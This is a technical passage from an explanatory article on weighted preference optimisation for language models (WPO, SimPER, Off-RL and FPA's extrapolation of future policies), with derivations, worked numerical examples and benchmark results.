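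With the simplest weights, $\nabla_\theta w(y) = w(y)\,s(y)/|y|$, where $s(y)$ is again the gradient of the response's log-probability. Collecting terms gives the coefficients

$$C_w = W\left[\beta\sigma(-\beta m) - \frac{\ell}{|y_w|}\right], \qquad C_l = W\left[\beta\sigma(-\beta m) + \frac{\ell}{|y_l|}\right]$$

The loss $\ell$ is always positive, so the extra term lowers the probability of both responses. This can reduce the weighted loss without teaching the model which response is better. For example, suppose the two responses have equal length and the geometric mean of the token probabilities falls from 0.90 to 0.45 in both. The margin stays the same, but $W$ falls from 0.81 to 0.20, so the weighted loss drops by three quarters.

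How much this matters depends on $\beta$ and response length. Zhou and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$. At a margin of zero with 300-token responses, the rejected coefficient would be 2.7 times the chosen one, well above the 0.74 at which the chosen response's probability stopped rising in the earlier two-gradient example. If the chosen response had fewer than 139 tokens, $C_w$ would be negative at the start, so training would lower that response's probability.

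The stop-gradient removes the extra term and leaves $C_w = C_l = W\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. This also matches the thought experiment, in which DPO trains on the sampled pairs as ordinary data, with no weight to differentiate.

The two coefficients are equal, so their ratio is 1, as in DPO. WPO therefore also lowers the probability of the chosen response on any pair where DPO would. It takes a smaller step when either response is unlikely, which gives more influence to pairs that the policy might still produce. The logged loss can fall just because the weights have fallen, and logging the unweighted DPO loss alongside it helps show when this happens.

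### What WPO gained, and on which tasks

Zhou and colleagues trained two models, Mistral-base (7B) and Llama-3-Instruct (8B), on two kinds of data. The off-policy data were about 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses came from other models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2. For the hybrid data, they sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, added one from GPT-4-turbo, and had GPT-4-turbo score all six. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, where an automated judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4-turbo. The figures are percentage win rates, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers, with standard deviations over five seeds.

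| Model and data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-base, off-policy | 20.6 (0.7) | 24.4 (1.4) |
| Llama-3-Instruct, off-policy | 28.2 (0.5) | 33.8 (1.3) |
| Mistral-base, hybrid | 37.9 (1.2) | 42.0 (1.7) |
| Llama-3-Instruct, hybrid | 44.2 (1.2) | 45.8 (1.3) |

WPO gained 3.8 and 5.6 points on off-policy data. DPO gained 16 to 17 points from switching to hybrid data, but that gain can't all be attributed to fresh samples, because the hybrid data also contain answers and scores from the model used as the benchmark opponent. The headline figure of 76.7 per cent comes from a stronger base model, Gemma-2-9b-it, and a different reward model, so it doesn't measure the effect of the weights.

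Alignment accounts for more than half of the gain on Mistral. The win rate was 22.0 without alignment, 23.0 with greedy alignment and 24.4 with sampled alignment. These differences are about as large as the standard deviation across seeds, so the ranking of greedy and sampled alignment is uncertain.

Adding the weights to IPO raised its win rate from 25.0 to 29.4. SimPO, a length-normalised relative of DPO with no reference model, gained only 0.4 points. KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, rose from 14.9 to 21.1. The SimPO and KTO baselines were other groups' published checkpoints, so differences in training may explain part of their gains.

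The clearest sign that the weights stabilise training came from longer runs. Over five epochs on UltraFeedback, DPO's performance fell sharply after the second epoch, while WPO's held steady. DPO's best epoch was still below WPO, so stopping DPO early would not have closed the gap.

The weights did not prevent a loss of mathematical ability. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, every preference-trained model scored below its starting point, and WPO scored below DPO in three of the four settings. Llama-3-Instruct fell from 75.8 per cent to 75.1 with hybrid DPO and to 66.7 with hybrid WPO. The training data were general instructions rather than mathematics, so these results don't establish how WPO would do if trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. However, a higher AlpacaEval score is not evidence of better reasoning.

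### Which response needs to be on-policy?

Zhou and colleagues also trained variants that weight each pair by the probability of only one of its responses. Using the rejected response worked about as well as full WPO. Using the chosen response was consistently worse than WPO, and in most settings worse than plain DPO. They conclude that rejected responses should be on-policy, and that this matters less for chosen responses.

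The experiment changed only the weights, so the benefit may come more from shrinking updates on unlikely rejected responses than from any resemblance to on-policy data. A rejected response's log-probability has no lower bound, so training can keep pushing it down. A weight based on the rejected response shrinks the update as that response's probability falls, while a weight based on the chosen response lets training keep penalising answers the model has already stopped giving. Fresh rejected responses would be on-policy and would also avoid these wasted penalties, since the model still gives those answers.

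*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (October 2026) shows that on-policy rejected responses are not enough. Vu, Zhao and Wang trained speech models that generate audio as tokens, using real recordings as the chosen responses and the model's own samples from before training as the rejected ones. The table shows results for one model, CosyVoice. Word error rate measures how many words a speech recogniser gets wrong in the output, and the last two columns give the average change in log-probability per token.

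| | $\beta$ | Word error rate (%) | Recordings | Model's own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.87 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59 | −0.348 | −1.448 |
| WPO | 0.1 | 4.81 | −0.295 | −1.191 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78 | −3.473 | −22.301 |
| WPO | 0.01 | 25.57 | −3.467 | −8.446 |

At $\beta = 0.01$, the value that worked in WPO's own experiments, both methods ruined the model. WPO's weights more than halved the fall in the probability of the model's own samples, but the probability of the recordings fell as much as under DPO. APO-zero and NCA, two losses that act on the chosen and rejected scores separately, kept the error rate between 3.67 and 3.77 per cent at both values of $\beta$.

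The outcome also depended on the chosen speech. Both methods improved on the starting model at $\beta = 0.1$ when another model, Qwen3-TTS, supplied the chosen speech, with error rates of 3.27 per cent for DPO and 3.22 for WPO. On a second speech model, GPT-SoVITS, training on recordings raised the error rate from 9.50 to 18.12 per cent with DPO and to 13.03 with WPO. Vu and colleagues report point estimates and do not claim significance, so the small gaps mean little. The large gaps suggest that WPO makes some failures less severe but does not prevent them.

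Adam and similar optimisers can largely cancel the effect of a general decline in the pair weights. They divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient size, so if the weights of all pairs fall tenfold over a few thousand steps, the gradients shrink tenfold but the step size stays roughly the same. Differences in weight between pairs still affect the update. If the weights are meant to slow training down, the learning rate may need to fall as well.

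### SimPER and Off-RL

WPO attaches its weights to an existing loss. In SimPER, which Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced, a similar weight follows from differentiating the objective. The loss uses no reference model and has no hyperparameters:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -\,\bar p(y_w) + \bar p(y_l)$$

The name refers to perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, which equals $1/\bar p(y)$. Since $\nabla_\theta \bar p(y) = \bar p(y)\,s(y)/|y|$, gradient descent has the coefficients

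$$C_w = \frac{\bar p(y_w)}{|y_w|}, \qquad C_l = \frac{\bar p(y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

Off-RL, the offline policy gradient from the revised FPA paper, maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{Off-RL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\bar p(y)\right]$$

with a reward $R$ of +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. The two objectives agree on pairs. Adding up $R\,\bar p(y)$ over a pair gives $\bar p(y_w) - \bar p(y_l)$, which is $-\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}}$. Maximising one is therefore the same as minimising the other, and the gradients are identical. (Averaging over single responses instead of adding within pairs only introduces a factor of ½.) Oh and colleagues give this proof at greater length, and mention that LG AI Research has used SimPER in industrial post-training. Off-RL is the more general of the two because it needs no pairs. If one of eight sampled solutions is correct, it can train on all eight.

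Neither objective needs a stop-gradient as written. The probability here is the thing to maximise, and lowering a correct response's probability makes the objective worse, so there is no shortcut like the one in WPO. But the same gradient also comes from a weighted log-probability:

$$\nabla_\theta \bar p(y) = \nabla_\theta\left(\text{sg}\big[\bar p(y)\big]\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}\right)$$

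The stop-gradient is essential in this form. Without it, the derivative is $\bar p(y)\,(1 + \log \bar p(y))\,s(y)/|y|$, which changes sign when $\bar p(y)$ is below $1/e$, or about 0.37. The update would then lower the probability of correct solutions that the model already assigns low probability. The weighted form is useful because any other number can replace $\bar p(y)$, including a predicted probability, as in FPA.

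SimPER's loss always lies between −1 and 1, so pushing down a rejected response can lower the loss only by a limited amount. In the earlier example with two answers, 1,000 unweighted updates pushing one answer down moved their logits nearly 1,000 apart. If each update is also multiplied by that answer's probability, the updates shrink as the probability falls, and the logits end up only about 7 apart, with the answer at a probability of 0.001.

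SimPER is stable because its coefficient goes to zero, while DPO's depends only on the margin. Xiao and colleagues argue instead that SimPER balances a factor of $1/\pi_\theta(y_l)$ in DPO's rejected gradient, but that factor cancels, as it does in the FPA paper's similar claim. They did find on Mistral-7B that chosen likelihoods declined less under SimPER than under SimPO with any of the hyperparameters they tried.

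### One weight per pair or two

WPO applies the same coefficient to both responses, whereas SimPER applies a separate one to each. The table shows how these coefficients change, as percentages of their starting values, for two 300-token responses whose tokens all start at a probability of 0.90. It uses $\beta = 0.1$ and no alignment in WPO.

| Token probabilities after training | DPO, both | WPO, both | SimPER, chosen | SimPER, rejected |
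|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen 0.90, rejected 0.81 | 8 | 7 | 100 | 90 |
| Chosen 0.81, rejected 0.81 | 100 | 81 | 90 | 90 |
| Chosen 0.45, rejected 0.45 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

When only the rejected response falls, DPO's sigmoid already shrinks the update, and WPO's weight adds little. When both responses fall together, the margin stays at zero and DPO continues at full strength. Current-policy weights help in this case, but length normalisation makes them change slowly. In the second row, each response has become about fifty trillion times less likely, but SimPER's coefficients have shrunk by only a tenth.

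The revised FPA paper reports a matching observation from the long Off-RL run mentioned earlier. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, started to drop at around 14,000 steps, and the weights of incorrect solutions began to fall below 0.2 in large numbers only after that.

Separate weights can change the ratio $C_l/C_w$, which determines whether entanglement lowers the chosen response's probability. For responses of equal length, SimPER's ratio is $\bar p(y_l)/\bar p(y_w)$. When $\bar p(y_w)$ is 0.90, this ratio is below the 0.74 of the earlier example only if $\bar p(y_l)$ is below 0.67. Two solutions that share most of their steps will rarely have per-token probabilities that far apart at the start. If the model gives the incorrect solution the higher per-token probability, the ratio is above 1 and SimPER begins in a worse position than DPO. Another drawback of separate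 weights is that when a chosen response loses probability, the gradient that would raise it again also shrinks.

Results in mathematics don't show a general advantage over DPO. In the revised version, Oh and colleagues compared the two on seven benchmarks, with these average accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Before training | DPO | Off-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.75 | 47.85 | 46.26 |
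| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.56 | 45.58 | 47.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.63 | 29.66 | 29.67 |

Off-RL was 1.6 points behind on one model, 1.8 ahead on another and level on the third.

### When off-policy data need no correction

The case for weighting assumes that off-policy data need correcting. Yao and colleagues dispute this for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, in the version that samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward $\bar r$. The usual derivation requires responses from the current policy, but Yao and colleagues derive the method without assuming anything about where the responses came from.

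It starts from the objective behind DPO, with the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference: maximise the reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_t$. The solution $\pi$ satisfies, for any two responses,

$$r_1 - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} = r_2 - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}$$

This holds for every pair of responses, whoever wrote them. A loss can therefore penalise the squared difference between the two sides, summed over all pairs of stored responses to a prompt. Now take one gradient step from $\pi = \pi_t$. Both log-ratios are zero there, so the difference between the sides is just $r_1 - r_2$, and the step is proportional to

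$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, s(y_i)$$

That is the REINFORCE update, without any importance ratio. For one correct and one incorrect response, it reduces to $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$, the direction of DPO's first update. The squared terms can also be weighted by any positive numbers without changing the solution, because every term is zero there. The weights only affect which pairs dominate a single step, or which dominate the compromise when the model can't make every term zero.

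The argument doesn't guarantee a good policy from arbitrary data. Yao and colleagues give a counterexample with three actions with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, which make up 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 of the dataset. The average reward is 0.58. Each action's push is its share of the data times the difference between its reward and the average, giving −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. The policy converges to the second action because the best one is rare in the data.

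Exact importance weights would remove the influence of these proportions, but multiplying by the policy's probability alone does not. Without length normalisation, Off-RL's objective is the sum over actions of each action's share of the data, times its reward, times its probability under the policy. This is largest when the policy always takes the action with the highest product of share and reward, which is again the second action. The missing denominator therefore does practical harm here. It does less harm in mathematics, where all correct solutions have the same reward, so favouring the most common one reduces variety rather than accuracy.

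Yao and colleagues then tested what importance ratios contribute. GRPO, a widely used online method, multiplies each token's gradient by its importance ratio and clips. Clipping drops a token's gradient if the response was bad and the token's ratio is below 0.8, or if the response was good and the ratio is above 1.2. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with clipping, once multiplying gradients by the ratios and once not. The two versions performed almost identically, while REINFORCE without clipping collapsed.

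So the multiplier was unnecessary, but training still had to use the current policy's probabilities in some way. Clipping compares them with the old policy's and sets the weight to one or zero. On a 300-token rejected response, it stops directly pushing the response's probability down once the log-ratio reaches about −67, whereas an unweighted penalty would continue indefinitely.

A wider clipping range, from 0.4 to 3, sped up training without instability in every setting but one. In the stress test where all data came from the initial model, as in DPO and Off-RL, it made learning faster but less stable. Online training can renew its data before the policy has moved far, but with a fixed dataset, the loss alone must restrain the policy for the whole run. Clipping and the weights in WPO and Off-RL all restrain the policy using its current probabilities, so the coefficient lag remains.

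## Estimating the future policy from two sets of logits

FPA weights a stored response by a predicted probability instead of its current one. To make the prediction, it extends the line that runs from the reference logits $h_{\text{ref}}$ through the current logits $h_\theta$ at each position in the response:

$$\hat\pi_\theta = \text{softmax}\big((1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

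The expression in the brackets equals $h_\theta + \lambda(h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}})$, so it adds $\lambda$ times the movement so far to the current logits. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is the current policy, and at $\lambda = 1$ it repeats the whole movement. Oh and colleagues use this formula in both versions of their paper.

Log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant at each position, and the softmax ignores such constants. The same estimate is therefore a ratio of powers of the two probabilities:

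$$\hat\pi_\theta(v) = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\pi_\theta(v)^{1+\lambda}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)^{\lambda}}, \qquad N = \sum_u \frac{\pi_\theta(u)^{1+\lambda}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)^{\lambda}}$$

Every probability here is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens, which the notation omits. The normaliser $N$ makes the estimates add up to 1.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. Training has moved some probability from A to B and left C where it was.

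| Token | Reference | Current | Estimate, $\lambda=1$ | Estimate, $\lambda=2$ | Estimate, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.397 | 0.300 | 0.011 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.508 | 0.614 | 0.975 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.014 |

At $\lambda = 1$, each unnormalised entry is the current probability squared, divided by the reference probability. This gives 0.417, 0.533 and 0.100, and dividing each by their sum, 1.05, gives the column in the table.

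As $\lambda$ grows, the estimate concentrates on the token with the highest log-ratio, however rare that token is. Suppose a fourth token has gone from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, a tenfold rise that could easily be a side effect of an unrelated update. At $\lambda = 2$ the formula multiplies its current probability by 100, to about 0.001. At $\lambda = 5$ it multiplies it by 100,000, and if the other tokens' probabilities have barely changed, this token gets half the total probability after normalisation.

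The formula also enlarges rounding errors. The FPA runs use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can shift a logit in that range by up to 0.0625. At $\lambda = 2$, the formula multiplies the current logit's error by three and the reference logit's by two. The combined error can reach 0.31, enough to change a token's estimated odds by more than a third. Early in training, the real change in the logits may be smaller than this error, which is a good reason to compute and combine both sets of logits at higher precision.

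### Why an unmoved token gets a lower estimate

Token C has the same probability under the reference and the current policy, yet its estimate falls. A short derivation, which does not come from the FPA paper, gives the general rule. Take the logarithm of the ratio of powers and subtract the current log-probability:

$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(v) - \log\pi_\theta(v) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)} - \log N$$

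The last term is a known quantity. The Rényi divergence, a family of distances between distributions that includes the KL divergence as the special case of order 1, has the following form at order $1+\lambda$:

$$D_{1+\lambda}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_u \frac{\pi_\theta(u)^{1+\lambda}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)^{\lambda}}$$

The sum is $N$, so $\log N = \lambda D_{1+\lambda}$ and

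$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(v) - \log\pi_\theta(v) = \lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)} - D_{1+\lambda}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical at that position and positive otherwise. A token's estimated probability is therefore higher than its current one only if its log-ratio exceeds the divergence. In the example, the divergence at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.049. Token B's log-ratio of 0.288 exceeds this, so its estimated probability is higher. Token C's log-ratio is zero, so its estimated log-probability is 0.049 lower than its current one.

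This makes sense if the logits move in a straight line. Along such a line, a token's log-probability is a concave function of distance, because the log-normaliser subtracted from its logit is convex. A token with the same probability at two points must therefore have been more probable in between, and its probability must fall afterwards. Halfway from the reference to the current policy, token C would have had a probability of 0.1006, so its probability would already have been falling when it reached the current policy.

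Summing the rule over positions gives the predicted change in a whole response's log-probability, which is $\lambda$ times the response's log-ratio minus the sum of the divergences at all its positions. Suppose a correct 300-token solution has gained 2 units of log-probability, but the average divergence per position is 0.01. The divergences add up to 3, so at $\lambda = 1$ the predicted change is a loss of 1 unit. After length normalisation, this lowers the solution's weight by only 0.3 per cent. In the revised version of the FPA paper, the estimated probabilities of correct solutions dipped slightly at the start of training. Oh and colleagues attribute the dip to gradient entanglement, and the normaliser may also have contributed.

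The normaliser matters more for rejected responses. In the earlier 300-token rejected solution, the probability of each token fell from 0.90 to 0.81, so a length-normalised weight shrank by only 10 per cent. If the probabilities of the other tokens at each position all grew in proportion, from a total of 0.10 to 0.19, the estimated probability of each token in the response is 0.67 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.49 at $\lambda = 2$, compared with 0.73 and 0.66 without the normaliser. Extrapolation therefore increases the cut in the weight from 10 per cent to 26 per cent at $\lambda = 1$ and 46 per cent at $\lambda = 2$, and a large part of the cut at $\lambda = 2$ comes from the normaliser.

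This estimate needs the reference logits of all tokens at every position, because the normaliser sums over the entire vocabulary. Some DPO implementations run the reference policy once before training and save only the log-probability it gives to each response. Those log-probabilities are enough to compute a margin, but not this estimate. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 300-token response requires 45 million reference logits, so running the frozen reference policy alongside the current one is usually easier than storing them.

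### How far ahead the estimate reaches

Suppose the logits move in a straight line at constant speed $v$, starting from the reference policy, so that after $t$ updates $h_t = h_{\text{ref}} + t\,v$. Then

$$(1+\lambda)\,h_t - \lambda\,h_{\text{ref}} = h_{\text{ref}} + (1+\lambda)\,t\,v = h_{(1+\lambda)t}$$

The estimate made at update $t$ is exactly the policy at update $(1+\lambda)t$. This is $\lambda t$ updates ahead, so $\lambda$ is the number of updates left until the target divided by the number already made.

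In the earlier one-token example, the rejected answer's probability started at 0.70 and fell to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.10 over three updates. After the first update, extrapolating with $\lambda = 1$ estimates the probability one update ahead as 0.30, compared with the actual 0.25. Using $\lambda = 2$ estimates it two updates ahead as 0.16, compared with 0.10. After the second update, looking one update ahead means extrapolating by half the number of updates so far, so the right strength is $\lambda = 0.5$, which gives 0.11, compared with 0.10. These probabilities are invented, so the close match is not evidence that real training behaves this way.

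FPA keeps $\lambda$ fixed, so its horizon grows throughout the run. With $\lambda = 2$, the estimate made at update 100 is for the policy at update 300, and the estimate made at update 5,000 is for the policy at update 15,000. Keeping the horizon at 500 updates would require $\lambda = 5$ at update 100 and $\lambda = 0.1$ at update 5,000. A fixed $\lambda$ therefore extrapolates only a short way at the beginning, when there is little movement to extend and much of it may be noise, and very far by the end.

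The policy does not move at a constant speed during training. The FPA runs used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. If movement is proportional to the learning rate and the rate falls to zero, a run covers a third of its total distance in about the first 17 per cent of its updates. After that, $\lambda = 2$ extrapolates to a policy beyond the end of the run. $\lambda$ is therefore safer to read as a ratio of distances than as a ratio of updates.

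Changes of direction are harder to handle because the formula uses only two points, the reference and the present. It can't distinguish a response that is still falling from one that fell and is now recovering. Suppose a correct solution's log-ratio dropped to −20 by update 1,000 and has climbed back to −10 by update 2,000. At $\lambda = 1$, the formula extends the overall movement to −20 or slightly lower, but the recent trend would put the log-ratio at +10 by update 4,000. FPA would keep lowering this solution's weight during the recovery until the log-ratio had risen above the accumulated divergence.

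### A longer run or a weaker penalty

Oh and colleagues cite two precedents for the extrapolation. One is *Spread Preference Annotation* (2024), by Kim and colleagues, on direct preference judgement by language models. The other is *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), in which Liu, Guo and colleagues wanted to find out how a model would behave under a different KL penalty without retraining it. They were not trying to predict a training run.

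Their derivation starts, like DPO's, from the solution of the RLHF objective, where the log-ratio of a response is $r/\beta$ plus a constant. So dividing $\beta$ by some number $a$ multiplies every log-ratio by $a$, apart from the constant. The policy for the weaker penalty is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{a}$$

With $a = 1+\lambda$ this is FPA's ratio of powers, applied to whole responses rather than single tokens. (Liu and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $a$, so their strength of 2 is FPA's strength of 1.) The result is exact, but its normaliser sums over every possible response, so Liu and colleagues approximate it by applying the formula token by token. This approximation leaves out how much probability each token should gain because of what can follow it.

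They tested this approximation against models retrained from scratch. In one experiment, they combined the logits of a summarisation model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ with those of its reference to imitate penalties between 0.2 and 0.01. PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged the summaries for 1,000 test queries. The imitations generally performed much like the models trained at those penalties, even in the three cases that required extrapolation, at FPA strengths of 1, 4 and 9.

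The generated text deteriorated at high strengths. Another model had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. At an FPA strength of 1 it invented less than at low strengths, but at 4 it copied the arguments word for word and wrote in fragments. FPA never generates text from its estimate, so this output can't reach a user or the training data. But the weights come from the same distribution, so they are also poor when its probability mass is on odd tokens.

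Training for longer is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty in one idealised case. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ is the response's reward, and then renormalises. After $k$ updates from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{k\eta r}$, which is the RLHF solution with penalty coefficient $\beta = 1/(k\eta)$. Training twice as long has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and the logits move in a straight line because the rewards never change.

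The estimate adds $\lambda$ times the policy's past movement, which assumes that the policy will keep moving. When judges disagree about a pair, DPO's ideal margin is finite and the policy stops moving once it reaches that margin, but the estimate still adds the past movement. The assumption is more reasonable for pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, where the ideal margin is infinite and the policy never reaches it.

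### Evidence that logits move in straight lines

The best evidence comes from online training. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model samples solutions and a program checks them. They had the base model write 64 solutions to each problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. At each saved checkpoint, they measured the log-probability of every token in these same solutions. They then fitted a straight line to each token's log-probability over training.

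$R^2$ measures the fit as the share of the variation over time that the line accounts for. Across twelve RLVR settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three training algorithms, the median token had an $R^2$ between 0.73 and 0.84, and between 60 and 74 per cent of tokens were above 0.7. Tokens whose log-probability changed most tended to have the straightest paths. Many were connecting words such as "wait" and "but", while tokens in routine calculations hardly changed. FPA's formula assumes that the logits themselves change linearly, and they fit a line even more closely, with an $R^2$ near 1.

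A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though, because the line is fitted to the whole run, while an extrapolation uses only the early part. For example, if a log-probability rises with the square root of time, a straight line fitted to the whole run has an $R^2$ of 0.96. But extrapolating linearly from the first quarter of the run to its end ($\lambda = 3$) predicts twice the true total change.

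Wang and colleagues also tested forecasts directly. They extrapolated the logits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using FPA's formula with a free choice of starting checkpoint, and used the result to answer test questions. It scored 44.6 per cent on AIME 2024, against 41.9 for the trained model, and also did better on three other benchmarks. They suggest that extrapolation continued the early improvement without the damage that sets in late in training. If so, the result is mixed, because extrapolation gave a better model but did not predict the damage that the method is meant to anticipate.

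Wang and colleagues extrapolated a model's weights instead of its logits, and their results show how the error grows with distance. Starting from checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose until the target reached about step 900, equivalent to a strength of 2 in FPA, and then declined. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated slope, which extrapolation multiplies. Their remedy was to alternate real training with extrapolated jumps, re-estimating the direction each time. The problem is milder in FPA because it recalculates its estimate at every update and never moves the policy to the extrapolated point, so a bad estimate gives one response the wrong weight for one update.

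It is less clear whether offline training is as straight as RLVR. Wang and colleagues attribute the straightness to noise: RLVR rewards or penalises every token in a solution according to the final answer, so many tokens get the wrong signal, and only frequent patterns remain after averaging. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given texts and has a much cleaner signal, produced a median token $R^2$ of only 0.34. Adding random sign flips to its loss raised the median $R^2$ for the weights from 0.43 to 0.58, but too much noise lowered it again. The comparison with RLVR is rough, because the supervised run also used a different dataset and a learning rate about a thousand times higher.

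Offline preference training resembles RLVR because one judgement of the final answer applies to every token. It also resembles supervised fine-tuning because it trains repeatedly on a fixed set of texts. Wang and colleagues' results don't show which resemblance matters more. They also don't show whether the pattern holds with learned reward models or in open-ended writing, so the case for extrapolation is weaker for general chat data than for mathematics.

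Two of their observations suggest how FPA might go wrong. The model weights stopped moving in straight lines near entropy collapse, when a policy loses nearly all variety in its output. They couldn't tell whether the collapse caused this or followed it. Either way, the estimate is likely to be worst close to a collapse, so FPA has to lower its stop-gradient weights well before then. They also advise starting a weight extrapolation 20 to 30 per cent into the available training, to skip an unstable opening phase, although the exact choice made little difference in their runs. FPA always starts from the reference policy and so includes that phase. Starting later would mean storing another checkpoint and running it alongside the current policy.

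### Testing the forecast on an offline run

The revised FPA paper tests extrapolation directly on an offline run. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with Off-RL and extrapolated from the reference policy through the checkpoint at 5,000 steps. They then compared the estimates with the policies the run reached at 10,000 and 20,000 steps, measuring KL divergence on MATH500 problems with eight samples per problem.

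The KL divergence between the unmodified 5,000-step policy and the 20,000-step policy was 12.69. Extrapolating with $\lambda = 2$ reduced it to 0.67, a drop of about 95 per cent. For small movements, KL divergence grows with the square of distance, so this corresponds very roughly to covering three quarters of the distance. The extrapolated policies were consistently closer to the later checkpoints than the unmodified policy was. This is strong evidence, at least in this run, that the movement from the reference to an early checkpoint contains much of the later movement.

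The best extrapolation strengths also fit the idea that strength sets a horizon, or how far ahead in training the estimate looks. If the logits moved in a straight line at constant speed, the right strengths would be 1 for the 10,000-step policy and 3 for the 20,000-step one. Strengths of 1 and 2 gave the closest estimates, so either the movement slowed down or 3 was not tried. A cosine schedule lasting 25,000 steps, the maximum in the paper's pilot study, would put the best strengths at about 0.8 and 1.6, close to the test results.

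The test covers only one model and one anchor, which comes late in training. The main mathematics experiments used at most 96,000 solutions (eight for each of 12,000 problems) and ran for at most three passes with a batch size of 64, so they ended by step 4,500 if a batch holds 64 solutions. The test therefore provides little evidence about forecasts from the first few hundred steps, when FPA has to start lowering the weights and has the least movement to extrapolate from.

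The divergence is also an average over the policy's behaviour on test problems, whereas FPA needs the future probability of particular stored solutions. The estimates could be accurate on average but poor for rare incorrect solutions. Comparing predicted with actual log-probabilities on the stored solutions would be a more relevant test, and any team with saved checkpoints could run it with little compute. A tougher baseline would be to sharpen the 5,000-step policy by lowering its sampling temperature, since this would also bring it closer to the later policies if training mostly makes a policy more confident.

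The test used a run without correction, in which the policy drifts in the way FPA is meant to prevent. Once the estimate sets the weights, the policy takes a different path. If the estimate predicts that an incorrect solution will lose most of its probability, the solution's weight drops and it loses less, so a successful correction makes the forecast wrong. In an FPA run, the estimate shows where the policy would go if its movement so far continued, and that movement already reflects earlier corrections. A test on such a run would have to check whether the estimates correctly rank solutions by how much probability they are about to lose. This ranking matters more than the exact values for choosing weights, and in practice Oh and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by validation accuracy rather than by forecast error.

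### Optimistic mirror descent

An intermediate version of the FPA paper invoked optimistic mirror descent, an older method that also bases its updates on a predicted point. Ordinary mirror descent, applied to a probability distribution with the KL divergence as its measure of distance, is the idealised training described above. Each update adds the step size times the gradient to the log-probabilities and renormalises. The optimistic version inserts a prediction into each update:

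1. Guess the next gradient, usually by reusing the last one, and take a provisional step with it.
2. Compute the gradient at that provisional point.
3. Return to the starting point and take the real step with the new gradient.

The standard illustration is a game in which one player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The solution is zero for both, but ordinary gradient steps spiral away from it. With a step size of 0.1, a thousand ordinary updates multiply the distance from the solution by about 145. A thousand optimistic updates reduce it to less than 1 per cent of its starting value, because each update uses the gradient at the players' predicted next position.

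Like the optimistic method, FPA evaluates terms at a predicted point. The optimistic method looks one update ahead, while FPA extends the whole movement since the start of training, which may be thousands of updates. FPA also computes only part of the gradient at the predicted point. It takes the Off-RL weight $\bar p(y)$ from there and the score from the current policy, whereas a full look-ahead would take both from the predicted point.

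The difference can reverse the effect. Suppose there are only two answers, and the rejected one has fallen from 0.90 to 0.70. With $\lambda = 1$, its predicted probability is 0.377. With the score again measured as $1-p$, where $p$ is the answer's probability, the push on the rejected answer is:

| Method | Weight | Score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-RL | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| FPA | 0.377 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
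| Full look-ahead | 0.377 | 0.623 | 0.23 |

FPA nearly halves the push, whereas a full look-ahead would make it slightly stronger than in plain Off-RL, because the larger score at the predicted point more than cancels the lower weight. So in this example FPA slows the fall because it leaves the score at its current value.

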